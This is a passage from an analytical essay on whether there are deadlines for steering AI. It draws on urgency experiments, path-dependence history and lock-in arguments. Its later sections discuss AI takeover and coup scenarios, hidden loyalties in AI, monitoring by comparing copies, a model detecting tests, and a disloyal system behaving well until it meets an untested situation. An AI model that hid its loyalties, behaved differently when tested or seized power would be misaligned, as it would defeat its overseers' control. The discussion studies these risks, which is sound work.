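Experiments with small rewards give more direct evidence about deadlines. *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu, 2018) reports research in which Meng Zhu, Yang Yang and Christopher Hsee gave people a choice between two tasks. ScienceAlert describes a version with 124 people, in which both tasks involved writing product reviews, but one earned three chocolates and the other five. Almost everyone chose five chocolates when the tasks differed only in the reward. When the three-chocolate task had to be finished within ten minutes and the other within 24 hours, 31% chose the smaller reward.

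Williams's *Why we prioritise urgency over importance* describes an experiment in which 35.3% of people chose a typing task that paid 12 cents over one that paid 16 cents when the deadline was five minutes, compared with 13.9% when it was 50 minutes. In another test, the shares were 48.1% and 7.3%. Five minutes was more than enough for the task, so people gained nothing by hurrying. Those who felt busy were especially likely to choose the urgent task, but reminding people of the payments as they chose removed the effect.

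Four cents is a trivial loss, and people may take more care when the stakes are high. Still, the experiments give a reason to worry that deadlines misdirect attention. A legislator with time for one bill might choose a weak one with a vote on Friday over a stronger one without a date. Campaigners can use this tendency, but so can anyone else with something to promote, whatever its merits.

Some related findings favor short deadlines. Zhu (2019), in *The Mere Deadline Effect*, found that people think a goal is harder when they have longer to reach it, even if the length of the deadline is unrelated to the goal's difficulty. According to Medical Xpress (2018), this can make them more likely to procrastinate or give up. A 2050 target might therefore seem more daunting than a 2030 target for a first step.

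How someone offers a choice also affects how urgent it seems. In a field experiment with 5,196 people, Reiff, Dai and colleagues (2023) found that inviting employees to raise their retirement savings either now or later reduced saving. In laboratory studies with another 5,080 people, participants took the offer of "later" as a sign that the matter could wait. They saw the matter as more urgent if they were offered the later option only after declining to act immediately. This suggests that asking people to act now, and offering a later option only to those who decline, could convey urgency without naming a date after which action is useless.

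### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Asayama and colleagues argue that people will lose trust in climate science if a predicted disaster doesn't arrive, but they don't measure this. Researchers can measure the effect of false alarms with tornado warnings, because forecasters issue many of them and soon learn which were false. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. This is what one would expect if false alarms make people slower to take shelter the next time.

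The study is observational, so some other difference between the areas could partly explain the result. A tornado warning also concerns the next few minutes, and the same household may hear dozens of them. Most people hear only a few deadlines for saving the planet and don't have to take shelter each time, so they may remember the failures less, or may judge them according to their own politics. The tornado evidence makes the cry-wolf argument more plausible, but it doesn't show how much trust a climate or AI campaigner would lose after one missed date.

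### Where the comparison with AI holds

Like the AI headlines described earlier, the 12-year headline reduced a range to one year and left out a condition. In both fields, people can also change the date, by cutting emissions or slowing AI development.

The main difference is that scientists can measure how fast a carbon budget runs down. They know roughly how much carbon dioxide people emit each year and how much warming it causes. AI has no equivalent, and the closest candidate is the computation needed to train a transformative system, which companies approach as they buy more chips and improve their algorithms. But the high end of the IPCC's range for the carbon budget of 580 billion tonnes was about five times the low end, whereas Cotra's reference points for the training requirement differed by a factor of 10¹⁷. The time left on a countdown clock for AI would therefore depend mostly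 on its designer's assumptions.

It is also easier to tell whether a climate deadline has passed than whether an AI deadline has. Scientists can eventually tell from temperature measurements when the world has reached 1.5°C. If a campaigner claims that humanity will lose its last chance to control AI in 2027, people may still be arguing in 2028 about whether that happened.

The objection about false cliff edges may be weaker for AI. Hulme rejects comparing climate change to an asteroid because climate damage grows gradually. People who fear an AI takeover describe something much more like an asteroid strike, since nobody could recover control afterward. If they are right, the lack of a cliff edge in climate change is not evidence against one in AI. But nobody can calculate the course of AI the way astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path.

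This leaves honest AI forecasters more exposed to the cry-wolf problem than climate scientists are. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 10% in any given year. Someone who warns every January that it could happen that year will be right to do so, but on average nine years will pass without a disaster before one happens. A public that counts each of those years as a failed prediction may have stopped listening by then.

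## Historical evidence on whether societies get stuck on a path

Nobody can yet observe whether AI will make society's path irreversible, but some technologies, laws and habits adopted over the centuries have proved very hard to abandon. Economists and historians usually explain this by path dependence, the lasting influence of early events. Mathematical models show how a path could become fixed, but historical evidence is needed to learn how often that happens and how often people later change course.

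### An urn with two balls

The simplest model of path dependence is an urn that holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another ball of the same color, and repeats this many times. Each red draw makes red more likely on the next draw.

After two draws, the urn holds four balls. The chance that both draws were red is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance that both were blue is the same, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. The urn is therefore equally likely to contain one, two or three red balls. Mailler (2023) shows in *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn* that after *n* draws, every number of red balls from 1 to *n* + 1 has the same chance, 1/(*n* + 1). The final share of red can be anything from almost 0% to almost 100%.

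In any single run, though, the share of red balls soon stops moving much, because each new ball is a smaller fraction of the total. If the urn holds *n* balls and half are red, the standard deviation of the final share (roughly, its typical distance from the average) is √(0.25/(*n* + 1)).

| Balls in the urn, half of them red | Standard deviation of the final share of red | Range with a 95% chance of containing the final share |
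|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 points | 21–79% |
| 100 | 5 points | 40–60% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 47–53% |

No single draw fixes the outcome, so the deadline for steering this urn depends on how much remaining uncertainty someone decides to ignore. If one ball is added each day and the split stays even, the standard deviation of the final split falls to 10 percentage points after about three weeks, 5 points after about three months, 1 point after nearly seven years and a tenth of a point after nearly 700 years.

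Acting early helps a great deal. Adding one extra red ball to the urn at the start raises the expected final share of red from 50% to 67%. With 100 balls already in the urn, the same extra ball raises it by only half a percentage point. The benefit shrinks steadily but never reaches zero.

A different rule can remove the influence of early draws. In another of Mailler's urns, drawing either color adds some balls of both, and one color's share always settles at about 37%, whether the urn started with one ball of each color or a million of one and one of the other. Societies mix in a similar way when people copy their neighbors, migrate and vote out governments, so it takes evidence to tell which urn a given society resembles.

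### Arthur's point of no return

*The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) reviews a general version of the urn, in which the chance of adding a black ball can be any function of the current share of black balls. If the leading color's chance of being added is always greater than its share of the balls, one color ends up with almost the whole urn. The economist W. Brian Arthur, who helped develop this version, thought many markets work like it.

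*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models two technologies competing for customers who arrive in random order. Half of the customers naturally prefer one technology and half prefer the other. The model assumes that a technology improves as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns.

Suppose the technologies are two messaging apps, A and B. Half of new customers would value A at $21 more than B if the apps were equally popular, and the other half would value B at $21 more. Each existing user makes an app worth $2 more to the next customer. While the apps have similar numbers of users, customers follow their own taste, so A's lead rises or falls by one at random with each new customer. Once A is 11 users ahead, its lead is worth $22 to the next customer, which outweighs the $21 difference in taste, so every later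 customer chooses A and the lead keeps growing.

This market has a true point of no return, the term used in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, and reaches it when one app gets 11 users ahead. Even someone who knew every dollar figure in the example couldn't predict when that would happen. It takes 121 customers on average, but about one time in ten it happens within the first 30 or so, and about one time in ten it takes roughly 250 or more. The odds also shift well before that point, and an app that leads by five users already has a 73% chance of winning.

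An earlier version of the article, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), shows that the worse technology may win, that knowing everyone's preferences isn't enough to predict the winner, and that small taxes or subsidies can't dislodge the winner afterward. In its example, when A leads by 11, a subsidy of just over $1 would persuade the next customer who naturally prefers B to choose B. When A leads by 100, the subsidy would have to exceed $179. Reversal gets steadily more expensive as the lead grows, but nothing in the model makes it impossible.

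Arthur also described conditions in which markets don't lock in. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads, because the good dam sites run out. If the benefits of popularity eventually level off, two technologies can keep sharing a market.

### The keyboard

The best-known real example is the typewriter keyboard layout. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged an alphabetical keyboard because his machine's typebars kept jamming. The gunmaker Remington took over production in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters, and rivals were developing machines that couldn't jam in the same way, some with more sensible layouts. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was standardizing on QWERTY.

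David attributes this mainly to touch typing, which began in the late 1880s on Remington's keyboard. A typewriter was of little use without a typist who knew its layout, and the more people used a layout, the cheaper it became for employers and typists. Retraining typists was expensive and rearranging keys was cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

QWERTY's success was a mistake only if a better layout was available. David relied on US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which faster typing on August Dvorak's rival layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed typing experiments and other evidence and found almost nothing to show that QWERTY is inferior. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) replies that the studies Liebowitz and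 Margolis cite put Dvorak ahead, by 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. It also concludes that QWERTY was about as good a solution to jamming as its designers could have found in 1873.

A keyboard layout can be 5% faster and still not be worth switching to. Suppose an office worker types for 460 hours a year and would need 100 hours to learn the new layout. It would save her about 22 hours a year, so she would take about four and a half years to make up the time spent learning. If Dvorak were 30% faster, in the middle of the range that Apple advertised in the 1980s, she would make up the time within a year.

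A typist can switch from QWERTY to Dvorak. Apple's IIc computer had a button for switching in the 1980s, and modern computers offer Dvorak in their settings. QWERTY has persisted for 150 years, but it was never irreversible. David wrote that the QWERTY story alone doesn't establish how much of the world works this way.

### When lasting choices are avoidable mistakes

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first degree, an early choice lasts but does no harm, as when a boy happens to part his hair on the left and does so for life. In the second, people come to regret a choice but couldn't have known better when they made it. In the third, people could have chosen an option they knew was better, but didn't.

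They illustrate this with the contest between the VHS and Beta videotape formats. If the formats were equally good, the victory of VHS was harmless. If Beta's advantages became clear only later, buyers were unlucky. If most buyers preferred Beta from the start but each was unaware that the others did too, they made an avoidable mistake. (Liebowitz and Margolis deny that Beta was better at all.)

A claim that society must act on AI before a deadline has to be about an avoidable mistake. Supporting it takes evidence that early choices last, and also that someone knows now which path is better and has a workable way to take it. Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that such mistakes are common, because people who would gain from a better path have a reason to organize the change. But they don't count an outcome as a mistake if getting everyone to switch would cost more than it gained, which makes avoidable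 mistakes rare partly by definition.

Regrets that people couldn't have foreseen are also relevant to AI, but they support a different kind of precaution. If nobody can tell which path is better, it makes sense to give something up to keep several open until more is known. Economists call the benefit of keeping them open option value. It is a reason to avoid commitments that would be hard to undo, but not to rush into a particular alternative.

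### Effects that last for centuries

The most influential study of persistence in countries' laws and wealth is *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, which Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson published in 2001. They argued that Europeans built institutions to protect property in colonies where they could safely settle, and institutions to extract wealth where disease killed them, and that both kinds outlasted independence. Across 64 former colonies, settlers' death rates accounted for over a quarter of the variation in ratings, made more than a century later, of how safe property was from seizure. Countries with better ratings were also much richer.

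A quarter of the variation in countries' ratings is a lot for such an old cause to explain, but it is far too little to show that a country's path is fixed. Guesses of a country's rating based on the settlers' death rate would typically be only about 15% closer than guessing the average every time.

The economist David Albouy objected in 2012 that 36 of the 64 countries had been assigned death rates from other countries. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson replied that his corrections dropped almost 60% of their sample despite good evidence about those places, and that their results became stronger when they limited the influence of extreme death rates.

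Nathan Nunn's *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades* (2008) estimated how many people traders had taken from each of 52 present-day African countries between 1400 and 1900, using shipping records and documents that gave enslaved people's ethnic origins. The countries that had lost the most people for their land area were on average the poorest in 2000. Nunn also found that traders had tended to take people from the more densely populated and developed areas, which is evidence against the explanation that poor regions sold more captives.

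The broadest criticism of such studies is that neighboring countries resemble one another in climate, religion and income, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. If 64 countries behave like 16 groups of four near-identical neighbors, the usual formula makes the margin of error half as large as it should be. A pattern that seems to have a one in 16,000 chance of arising by coincidence would then have a chance of about one in 20.

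In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Kelly used random numbers to generate pairs of unrelated patterns in which nearby places had similar values, then tested whether one predicted the other. Standard methods found strong relationships where there were none, and overstated their statistical significance by several orders of magnitude.

In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly applied three basic checks for geographical trends to 25 studies from leading journals. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant. According to his slides, *Understanding persistence* (2020), 14 of the 25 had reported relationships that chance should produce at most about once in a thousand tries. Conley and Kelly (2024) raised the same concern in a later paper, also called *The Standard Errors of Persistence*.

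This criticism doesn't rule out lasting effects of the past. Half of a large effect can still be important, and a result that isn't statistically significant is compatible with either a sizable effect or none. Some studies also include tests that a geographical trend alone would probably fail. Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon found in 2011 that Africans whose ethnic groups had lost more people to the slave trade trusted their neighbors and relatives less. Trust in Africa also rose with distance from the coast, where the slave ships had docked, but there was no such pattern in Asia.

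Even strong evidence that a condition persisted doesn't show why it did, and any claim that society must act before a deadline depends on the reason. A country that is poor because it has malaria and no ports would probably have stayed poor whatever its rulers did in 1700. Its poverty is persistent but not path dependent, so nobody missed a chance to prevent it. Researchers are also more likely to study events that seem to have had lasting effects than treaties and invasions whose effects faded within a generation, so published studies probably make persistence look more common than it is.

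### Paths that people left

Arthur's 1983 paper opens with an imaginary island where the first drivers may use either side of the road. Once enough of them choose one side, everyone else has to follow, and small rewards to individual drivers won't change that. However, a whole country can change sides, as Sweden did in 1967 when it switched from driving on the left to driving on the right.

Swedes used to drive on the left, although their neighbors drove on the right and most Swedish cars were built for driving on the right, with the steering wheel on the left. In a 1955 referendum, about 83% voted against changing. Parliament approved the change anyway in 1963, and the country switched at 5 a.m. on 3 September 1967. Workers had to change some 360,000 road signs, and cities had to buy or rebuild thousands of buses so that the doors were on the correct side. The switch cost about 628 million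 kronor, or roughly 80 kronor per person. Accidents fell at first, probably because people drove cautiously, but returned to normal within a few years.

A Swedish driver who switched to the right side of the road alone would have crashed, but the government could order everyone to switch at the same moment and spend four years preparing them for it. Delay would have made the change more expensive, because the number of cars was growing quickly. That is a good argument for acting early, even if switching would never have become impossible.

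Several lock-ins that Arthur named in 1983 have also ended. He included the programming language Fortran and the American color television system among technologies that "the future finds hard to escape". Fortran now survives mainly in scientific computing. American television stations shut down their main analog broadcasts in June 2009, after the government offered households $40 coupons toward converter boxes. In Arthur's account, gasoline cars gained their decisive lead over steam between 1896 and 1898. They kept it for more than a century, but by 2024 electric cars made up more than a fifth of new car sales worldwide.

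Phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer was harder because it required countries to cooperate. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and have since phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls.

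Several conditions made this possible. A few companies made most of the CFCs and could develop substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that refused to join, and richer members paid for much of the change in poorer ones. A 1997 study for the Canadian government estimated the worldwide cost through 2060 at $235 billion, about half the estimated savings from reduced damage to fisheries, crops and materials.

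The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly than policy changed, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. Scientists expect the Antarctic hole to close around 2066, nearly eighty years after the Montreal Protocol. The damage to the ozone layer is therefore reversible, but some people have developed fatal skin cancers in the meantime.

These cases show that societies can leave paths that looked fixed, but not how often they do, since anyone looking for examples of reversal will pick successes. In both Sweden and the ozone negotiations, governments could recognize a problem, agree on a remedy and enforce it. Some writers argue that advanced AI would take away those abilities, in which case past reversals would be a poor guide to what would happen then.

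### Turning points that people recognize afterward

Political scientists use the term "critical juncture" for a short period when people's choices are unusually likely to have lasting effects. The Black Death, which killed at least a third of Europe's population in the mid-1300s, is a standard example. The deaths made labor scarce. Peasants in western Europe used their stronger position to escape serfdom, while landlords in much of eastern Europe eventually tightened it. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that small differences in the power of peasants and landlords before the plague led to very different societies centuries later.

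The claim that we will soon lose the chance to steer AI implies that we are living through a critical juncture. But historians usually identify such periods long afterward, from their results. In 1848, revolutions broke out across much of Europe within a few months, and many people thought the old order was finished. Monarchs had regained control almost everywhere by the end of 1849. In 1873, nobody at Remington had reason to think that the order of the keys on its typewriter would still matter in 2026.

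Hindsight also makes turning points seem easier to recognize than they were. Suppose people describe 100 crises as decisive while they are happening, and ten turn out to be. A historian who studies only those ten will find that people recognized each one at the time, but anyone who believed all 100 claims would have been wrong 90 times.

In 2007, Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen proposed a partial remedy, which was to define a critical juncture by how much people's choices could have affected the outcome, whether or not anything changed. Historians would then also have to study near misses, in which change was possible but didn't happen. Under this definition, someone could in principle identify a critical juncture while it was happening, but only with evidence that several outcomes were still possible and that the choice between them would have lasting effects.

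History therefore gives more support to the claim that AI's early effects will last than to the claim that nobody will be able to undo them. Many technologies and institutions persist for generations. Irreversible losses do occur, as when a people is wiped out, but they seem rare among the rules and technologies that living people still use. It is rarer still for anyone to know in advance when a path will become impossible to change. Where a change does have an exact date, people usually chose that date themselves, as Sweden did when it switched to driving on the right at 5 a.m. on 3 September 1967.

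## Arguments that advanced AI could make a path permanent

Many rulers have wanted their laws or their religion to last forever. They failed because they died, lost wars, faced revolts or left successors who wanted something else. Some writers argue that advanced AI could remove all these causes of change.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the most detailed case that advanced AI could make a path permanent. It defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. This definition is close to AI Impacts' definition of HLMI and harder to meet than LEAP's definition of AGI.

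They also define lock-in unusually. A feature of the future is locked in once uncertainty about how it will turn out has fallen sharply, so that far fewer outcomes still have a real chance, even if change remains possible. In an interview with the newsletter Future Matters, Finnveden explained that if AI systems are designed to dislike a change, there is little point in asking whether they are unable to make it or just unwilling. By this definition, a democracy that had considered every argument it could think of and was unlikely to change its mind would be locked in too, though it could still change course. Evidence for this kind of lock-in therefore isn't necessarily evidence that a change is irreversible.

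### Storing values and carrying them out

Storing the aims of an institution's founders is the easiest step. Writing preserves some of what people believed, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about gene editing. An AI system could spend years questioning the founders about unusual cases, and later generations could consult it whenever the written rules were unclear.

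Engineers already know how to protect digital records from decay by keeping several copies and using the value that most copies have for each bit. If each copy has a 1% chance of getting a particular bit wrong before the next check, and the errors are independent, the majority of three copies will be wrong about 1 time in 3,400. With five copies it will be wrong about 1 time in 100,000, and with eleven about 1 time in 2 billion. An earthquake could destroy every copy in a building at once, so the institution would have to keep copies in different parts of the world.

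Making AI that pursues the stored aims faithfully is harder. Nobody has solved this "alignment" problem, but Finnveden and colleagues think a lasting institution could get by with solving an easier version of it. The institution would need only human-level AI, so people could still understand and check the AI's work. A power without rivals could also use slow and expensive safety methods, because it could forbid everyone else to use faster AI. If people build AGI widely without solving even this easier version, AI with unintended goals would probably take over, and ordinary politics would not return.

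Even AI that starts out faithful to its instructions could change as it learns. Suppose the founders told it to preserve democracy, and a century later one citizen has made a thousand digital copies of herself. The AI has to decide whether she gets one vote or a thousand, and that decision may alter what it counts as democracy in later cases. Storing the original instructions perfectly can't prevent this, because the change comes from applying them to new cases.

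The institution could restart several unused copies of the original AI, describe the case to each in a different order, and compare their answers. It could also regularly reset its ordinary AI workers to a tested state and have other systems supervise any that need a long memory. Comparing copies catches random drift, but it would miss a change caused by an argument that persuades every copy, because they would all shift in the same direction. Finnveden and colleagues answer that a sufficiently fearful institution could keep its AI away from such arguments, or even stop all progress in philosophy and technology. Permanence is therefore more plausible for a regime willing to stagnate than for one that wants to keep learning.

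Testing also has limits. About half the time, OpenAI's Astra model detected that researchers were testing it. Finnveden and colleagues argue that testers as capable as the AI would notice any clue that gave a test away. They concede that some situations are too expensive or difficult to simulate, and that a disloyal system could behave well until it met one of those. They propose extra supervision in unfamiliar situations and tools for reading an AI system's internal computations. They think it more likely than not that a willing institution could develop AI transparent enough for this.

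### Keeping out enemies and disasters

The last step begins with an institution that already has unchallenged military and economic power. It could survive a general strike because loyal AI would do all its essential work. To prevent a rebellion, it could assign an AI to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues think much less than this would probably be enough, as long as the institution could stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or leaving to found a rival power in space.

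It is hard to put a date on even one part of this argument, such as when watching everyone would become affordable. Finnveden and colleagues quote a 2022 price of about $10 an hour for computer hardware that may match a human brain. At that price, watching 8 billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times the world's output. They cite estimates that computing prices have fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. The annual cost would fall to $2.3 trillion, which a world government could afford, in ten years at the fastest rate and in about 32 years at the slowest.

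Natural disasters are a serious problem for the institution because a million years is long enough for very rare events. The philosopher Toby Ord has put the risk that a natural disaster ends human civilization at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If that risk stayed constant, the chance of at least one such disaster within a million years would be about 63%. To last that long, the institution would have to be much hardier than humanity. Finnveden and colleagues think it would be. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten people mainly by filling the sky with dust that kills crops, they argue, and machines could run on nuclear power until the dust settled.

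### What brought earlier regimes down

Finnveden and colleagues argue that the main causes that have made governments unstable so far might not apply to an institution run by AGI.

| Cause of change | Example | How AI might remove it | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aging and death | New leaders changed course in the Soviet Union and China | AI doesn't age, and better medicine might stop people from aging | Rulers who keep the same values as they learn |
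| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government or a single dominant power would have no foreign rivals | One power winning, or the major powers agreeing to unite |
| Rebellion | Soldiers launch a coup or decline to stop one | Loyal AI does the work of soldiers and police | AI that stays loyal |
| Technology that favors new values | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | A dominant power could control new inventions, and eventually there might be none left to make | No invention that lets a weak group defeat a strong one |

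Removing one cause would do little if the others remained. If each of the four causes had a 1% chance of ending a regime in any year, the regime would last about 25 years on average. Abolishing death would extend that to 33 years, and removing three of the causes would extend it to 100. An unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues cite, similarly found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. A regime would need a total risk of collapse below about 1 in 10 million per year to have a 90% chance of lasting a million years.

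### Possible, but how likely?

*AGI and Lock-in* is almost entirely about what people could build if they had AGI and wanted permanence badly enough. Finnveden and colleagues call their arguments about storage and disruption solid, and are less sure about alignment and drift. They are most confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, since it could do so by stagnating. They also think a society could probably stay stable for trillions of years unless it met aliens, and that even a skeptical reader should give at least a 20% probability that this is possible.

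They give no probability that anyone will build such an institution, and acknowledge that few people may want one that its founders couldn't later change. But they think some people would be tempted. Dictators have wanted lasting influence, and gentler groups might want to ban certain weapons or protect human rights forever. A society made rich by AI could afford more stability and could add it gradually. They see disagreement between powerful groups as a bigger obstacle than the expense.

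One of their arguments is that if a society has some fixed chance of entering a stable state every year, it will enter one eventually. That is true but doesn't create much urgency. With a chance of 0.1% a year, a society has a 63% chance of entering one within a thousand years but only a 2.4% chance within the 24 years to 2050. To argue that it will happen soon, one has to show that AI will raise the yearly chance a great deal.

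### Seizing power with AI

*AGI and Lock-in* leaves open how one institution would come to dominate, but a coup is one possibility. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take control in Moscow and gave up after three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines what could happen once a small group no longer needs people who might refuse. AI might obey one leader, have a hidden loyalty that its developers built in, or be so much better than everyone else's AI that whoever controlled it could overpower the state.

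An AI-enabled coup requires AI that can replace soldiers, planners and officials, which may come before AI that can do every job. It also requires that other people fail to notice the preparations or to build defenses with their own AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that the plotters would have to trust the AI to hand over the power it had seized for them, and could hardly use people to keep it under control during the coup. This may discourage careful plotters, but it is worse for everyone else, because a reckless attempt could give power to the AI.

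A successful coup wouldn't be permanent in itself, since the new rulers could quarrel, lose a war or be overthrown by their own AI. To stay in power indefinitely, they would have to complete the steps that *AGI and Lock-in* describes. The argument therefore gives a reason to prevent a few people from gaining control of AI-based military power, but it doesn't include a year in which this will happen.

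### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually took over these roles, a government could fund itself by taxing AI companies and would have less reason to care what citizens wanted. Voters might then find it harder to get laws passed that protected their wages or their influence over culture. Each loss would make the next one harder to resist, until people could no longer reverse the process.

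This could happen without an AI rebelling or any single decision looking disastrous. A town council that lets AI handle planning applications may save money and make better decisions. The worry is that thousands of sensible choices like this would leave nobody with the skill or power to take the work back.

The most doubtful premise is that people lose political power when others stop needing their labor. Retired people do little paid work, yet they have a lot of influence in most democracies because they vote, own property and have families who care about them. A defender of the argument could reply that pensioners rely on younger people to enforce the laws that protect them, and that a whole population without useful work would have no such group to rely on. There is no historical example of such a population, so it is hard to judge who is right.

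The process this argument describes also has no obvious point of no return. Influence lost over decades can become unrecoverable well before anyone notices, but citizens would have many chances to stop the loss along the way. A campaigner who wants to name a year would have to say which lost power is decisive and forecast when people will lose it.

### Inequality that never fades

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI and robots could make economic inequality permanent. Until now, investment by the rich has limited inequality by also raising wages, because new machines needed workers to run them. If AI and robots can run them instead, people who own nothing can't catch up by working, which is the fear behind the "permanent underclass" mentioned earlier.

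Differences in saving would then keep widening the gap. Suppose investments in machines return 10% a year. A rich family reinvests most of its return, so its wealth grows 8% a year, while a poorer family has to spend most of its return, so its wealth grows only 2%. After 24 years, the ratio of the rich family's wealth to the poorer family's will be almost four times what it was at the start.

Economists have standard reasons to doubt that this would go on forever. If some essential work still requires people, the bottlenecks described earlier could keep wages high. Rich families also spend money, give it away and divide it among their children. If a fortune is split between two heirs every 30 years, each heir's share of the economy shrinks unless the fortune grows about 2.3 percentage points a year faster than the economy. Governments can also tax capital, as Trammell and Patel recommended,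 although owners may move their assets to countries that don't.

If the owners also controlled the government, and especially the machines that do its policing, that remedy would disappear and the inequality could become irreversible. *AI-enabled coups* and *Gradual Disempowerment* describe this outcome. An estimate of when the inequality would become irreversible would therefore have to be based mostly on one of those arguments, because the economic argument concerns only how fast the gap widens.

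### Opinion loops between people and AI

Language models are trained on human writing, and people increasingly learn from what the models write. Tianyi Qiu and colleagues proposed in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that this loop could entrench existing opinions, including false ones.

A simple example shows how a chatbot might lead its users to converge on a mistake. Suppose the chatbot always gives its users' average opinion, and each user moves 10% of the way toward that answer in every round. The average never changes, but the differences between users shrink by 10% a round, so after 22 rounds only about a tenth of the original disagreement is left. If the average opinion was wrong, everyone ends up close to the same wrong opinion.

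Qiu and colleagues tested the idea with simulated conversations between language models and with records of how people had used ChatGPT. In the ChatGPT records, the variety of ideas dropped suddenly after new model versions were released and stayed lower. This is consistent with a feedback loop, but what people type to a chatbot isn't a direct measure of what they believe. A new version could also attract different users or change what existing users ask for. An experiment that randomly assigned people to use different models for several months would be better evidence.

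The claim that errors become permanent is much stronger than the claim that variety declines. In the example above, nobody learns anything from outside the loop, but real people see prices rise, bridges fall and neighbors disagree with them. AI companies could also deliberately train models on new evidence or unpopular opinions. The hypothesis seems most worrying for moral and religious questions, where experience corrects mistakes slowly if at all. Even there, it predicts a gradual narrowing, and Qiu and colleagues' evidence gives no year after which people could no longer change their minds.

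### From ten years in power to permanent power

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks several of these mechanisms could combine, and his paper *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) adds some that concern people and not just institutions. If people stopped aging, whoever was in power when AGI arrived could stay in power. Parents or governments might choose the values of the next generation, and a dictator might design his subjects to approve of him instead of relying on secret police. Zealots might alter their own brains so that no evidence could change their beliefs.

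MacAskill also describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that can probably stay in power for 10 years might use that time to secure another 20, then use those to secure another 40, and so on. At the start, it would need only enough technology to survive until the next improvement, not enough to rule permanently.

Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk of failure falls. If the government has a 90% chance of surviving each stage, it has only a 48% chance of surviving the first seven, which would last 1,270 years in total. If the risk starts at 10% and halves at every stage, the chance of surviving all of them is about 81%. MacAskill gives plausible reasons for the risk to fall, such as better surveillance and fewer rivals, but no evidence about how fast it would fall.

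His main example is less convincing. He suggests that the American founders could turn out to have achieved this kind of permanence if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds institutions on their liberal ideas. But those ideas have lasted about 250 years partly because Americans kept changing them. The original Constitution, for example, protected slavery and let states deny women the vote. Ideas that persist in this way would leave later generations a lot of room to choose.

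MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI taking control. Suppose, for example, that the future will be either good or bad, with even odds today. Variance falls by a third if events this century are certain to move the chance of a good future to either 79% or 21%. It also falls by a third on average if there is a one-in-three chance that this century settles the matter completely and a two-in-three chance that it changes nothing. In the first case, one outcome becomes much more likely, but people could still prevent it. Only the second case includes a point of no return, and his estimate is compatible with both.

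### Immortality without fixed values

*On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a 2022 Crooked Timber review of MacAskill's earlier book, identified three contentious claims in it: that society is fairly easy to change now, that people can shape future values, and that history tends to move from early flexibility to later rigidity. MacAskill had compared society to molten glass that will eventually cool and set. In the 2025 essay he compares it to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always stops. A wheel stops because of friction, so the comparison is only as good as his evidence that something similar will slow society down.

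The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AI would make society's path permanent. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that cities, companies and nations can outlive their members by centuries, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, but it keeps changing and tends to stop working well as the systems around it change. Living forever also doesn't give anyone control of the world, since many immortal beings could go on competing with one another.

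These are good objections to arguments that rely on immortality alone. Finnveden and colleagues rely more on restarting old copies and checking new ones, which no city or company can do with its founders. Hanson also doubts that AI systems would keep their values separate from everything else they learn. Finnveden and colleagues partly share this doubt, so they propose outside checks. Nobody knows whether these checks would work for centuries, because nobody has run a learning AI system for even a few decades.

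MacAskill wanted society to reflect for a long period before it made any irreversible choice, and accepted that some central rules would be needed to protect that period. Hanson's other objection is that a body strong enough to enforce such rules could itself freeze the world's values. One reply is to design institutions to resist all but approved kinds of change, such as voting. That might help, but the body would still decide which kinds of change to approve. People who call for strong action to prevent lock-in should therefore also explain how they would limit the power they create.

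### Competition between societies

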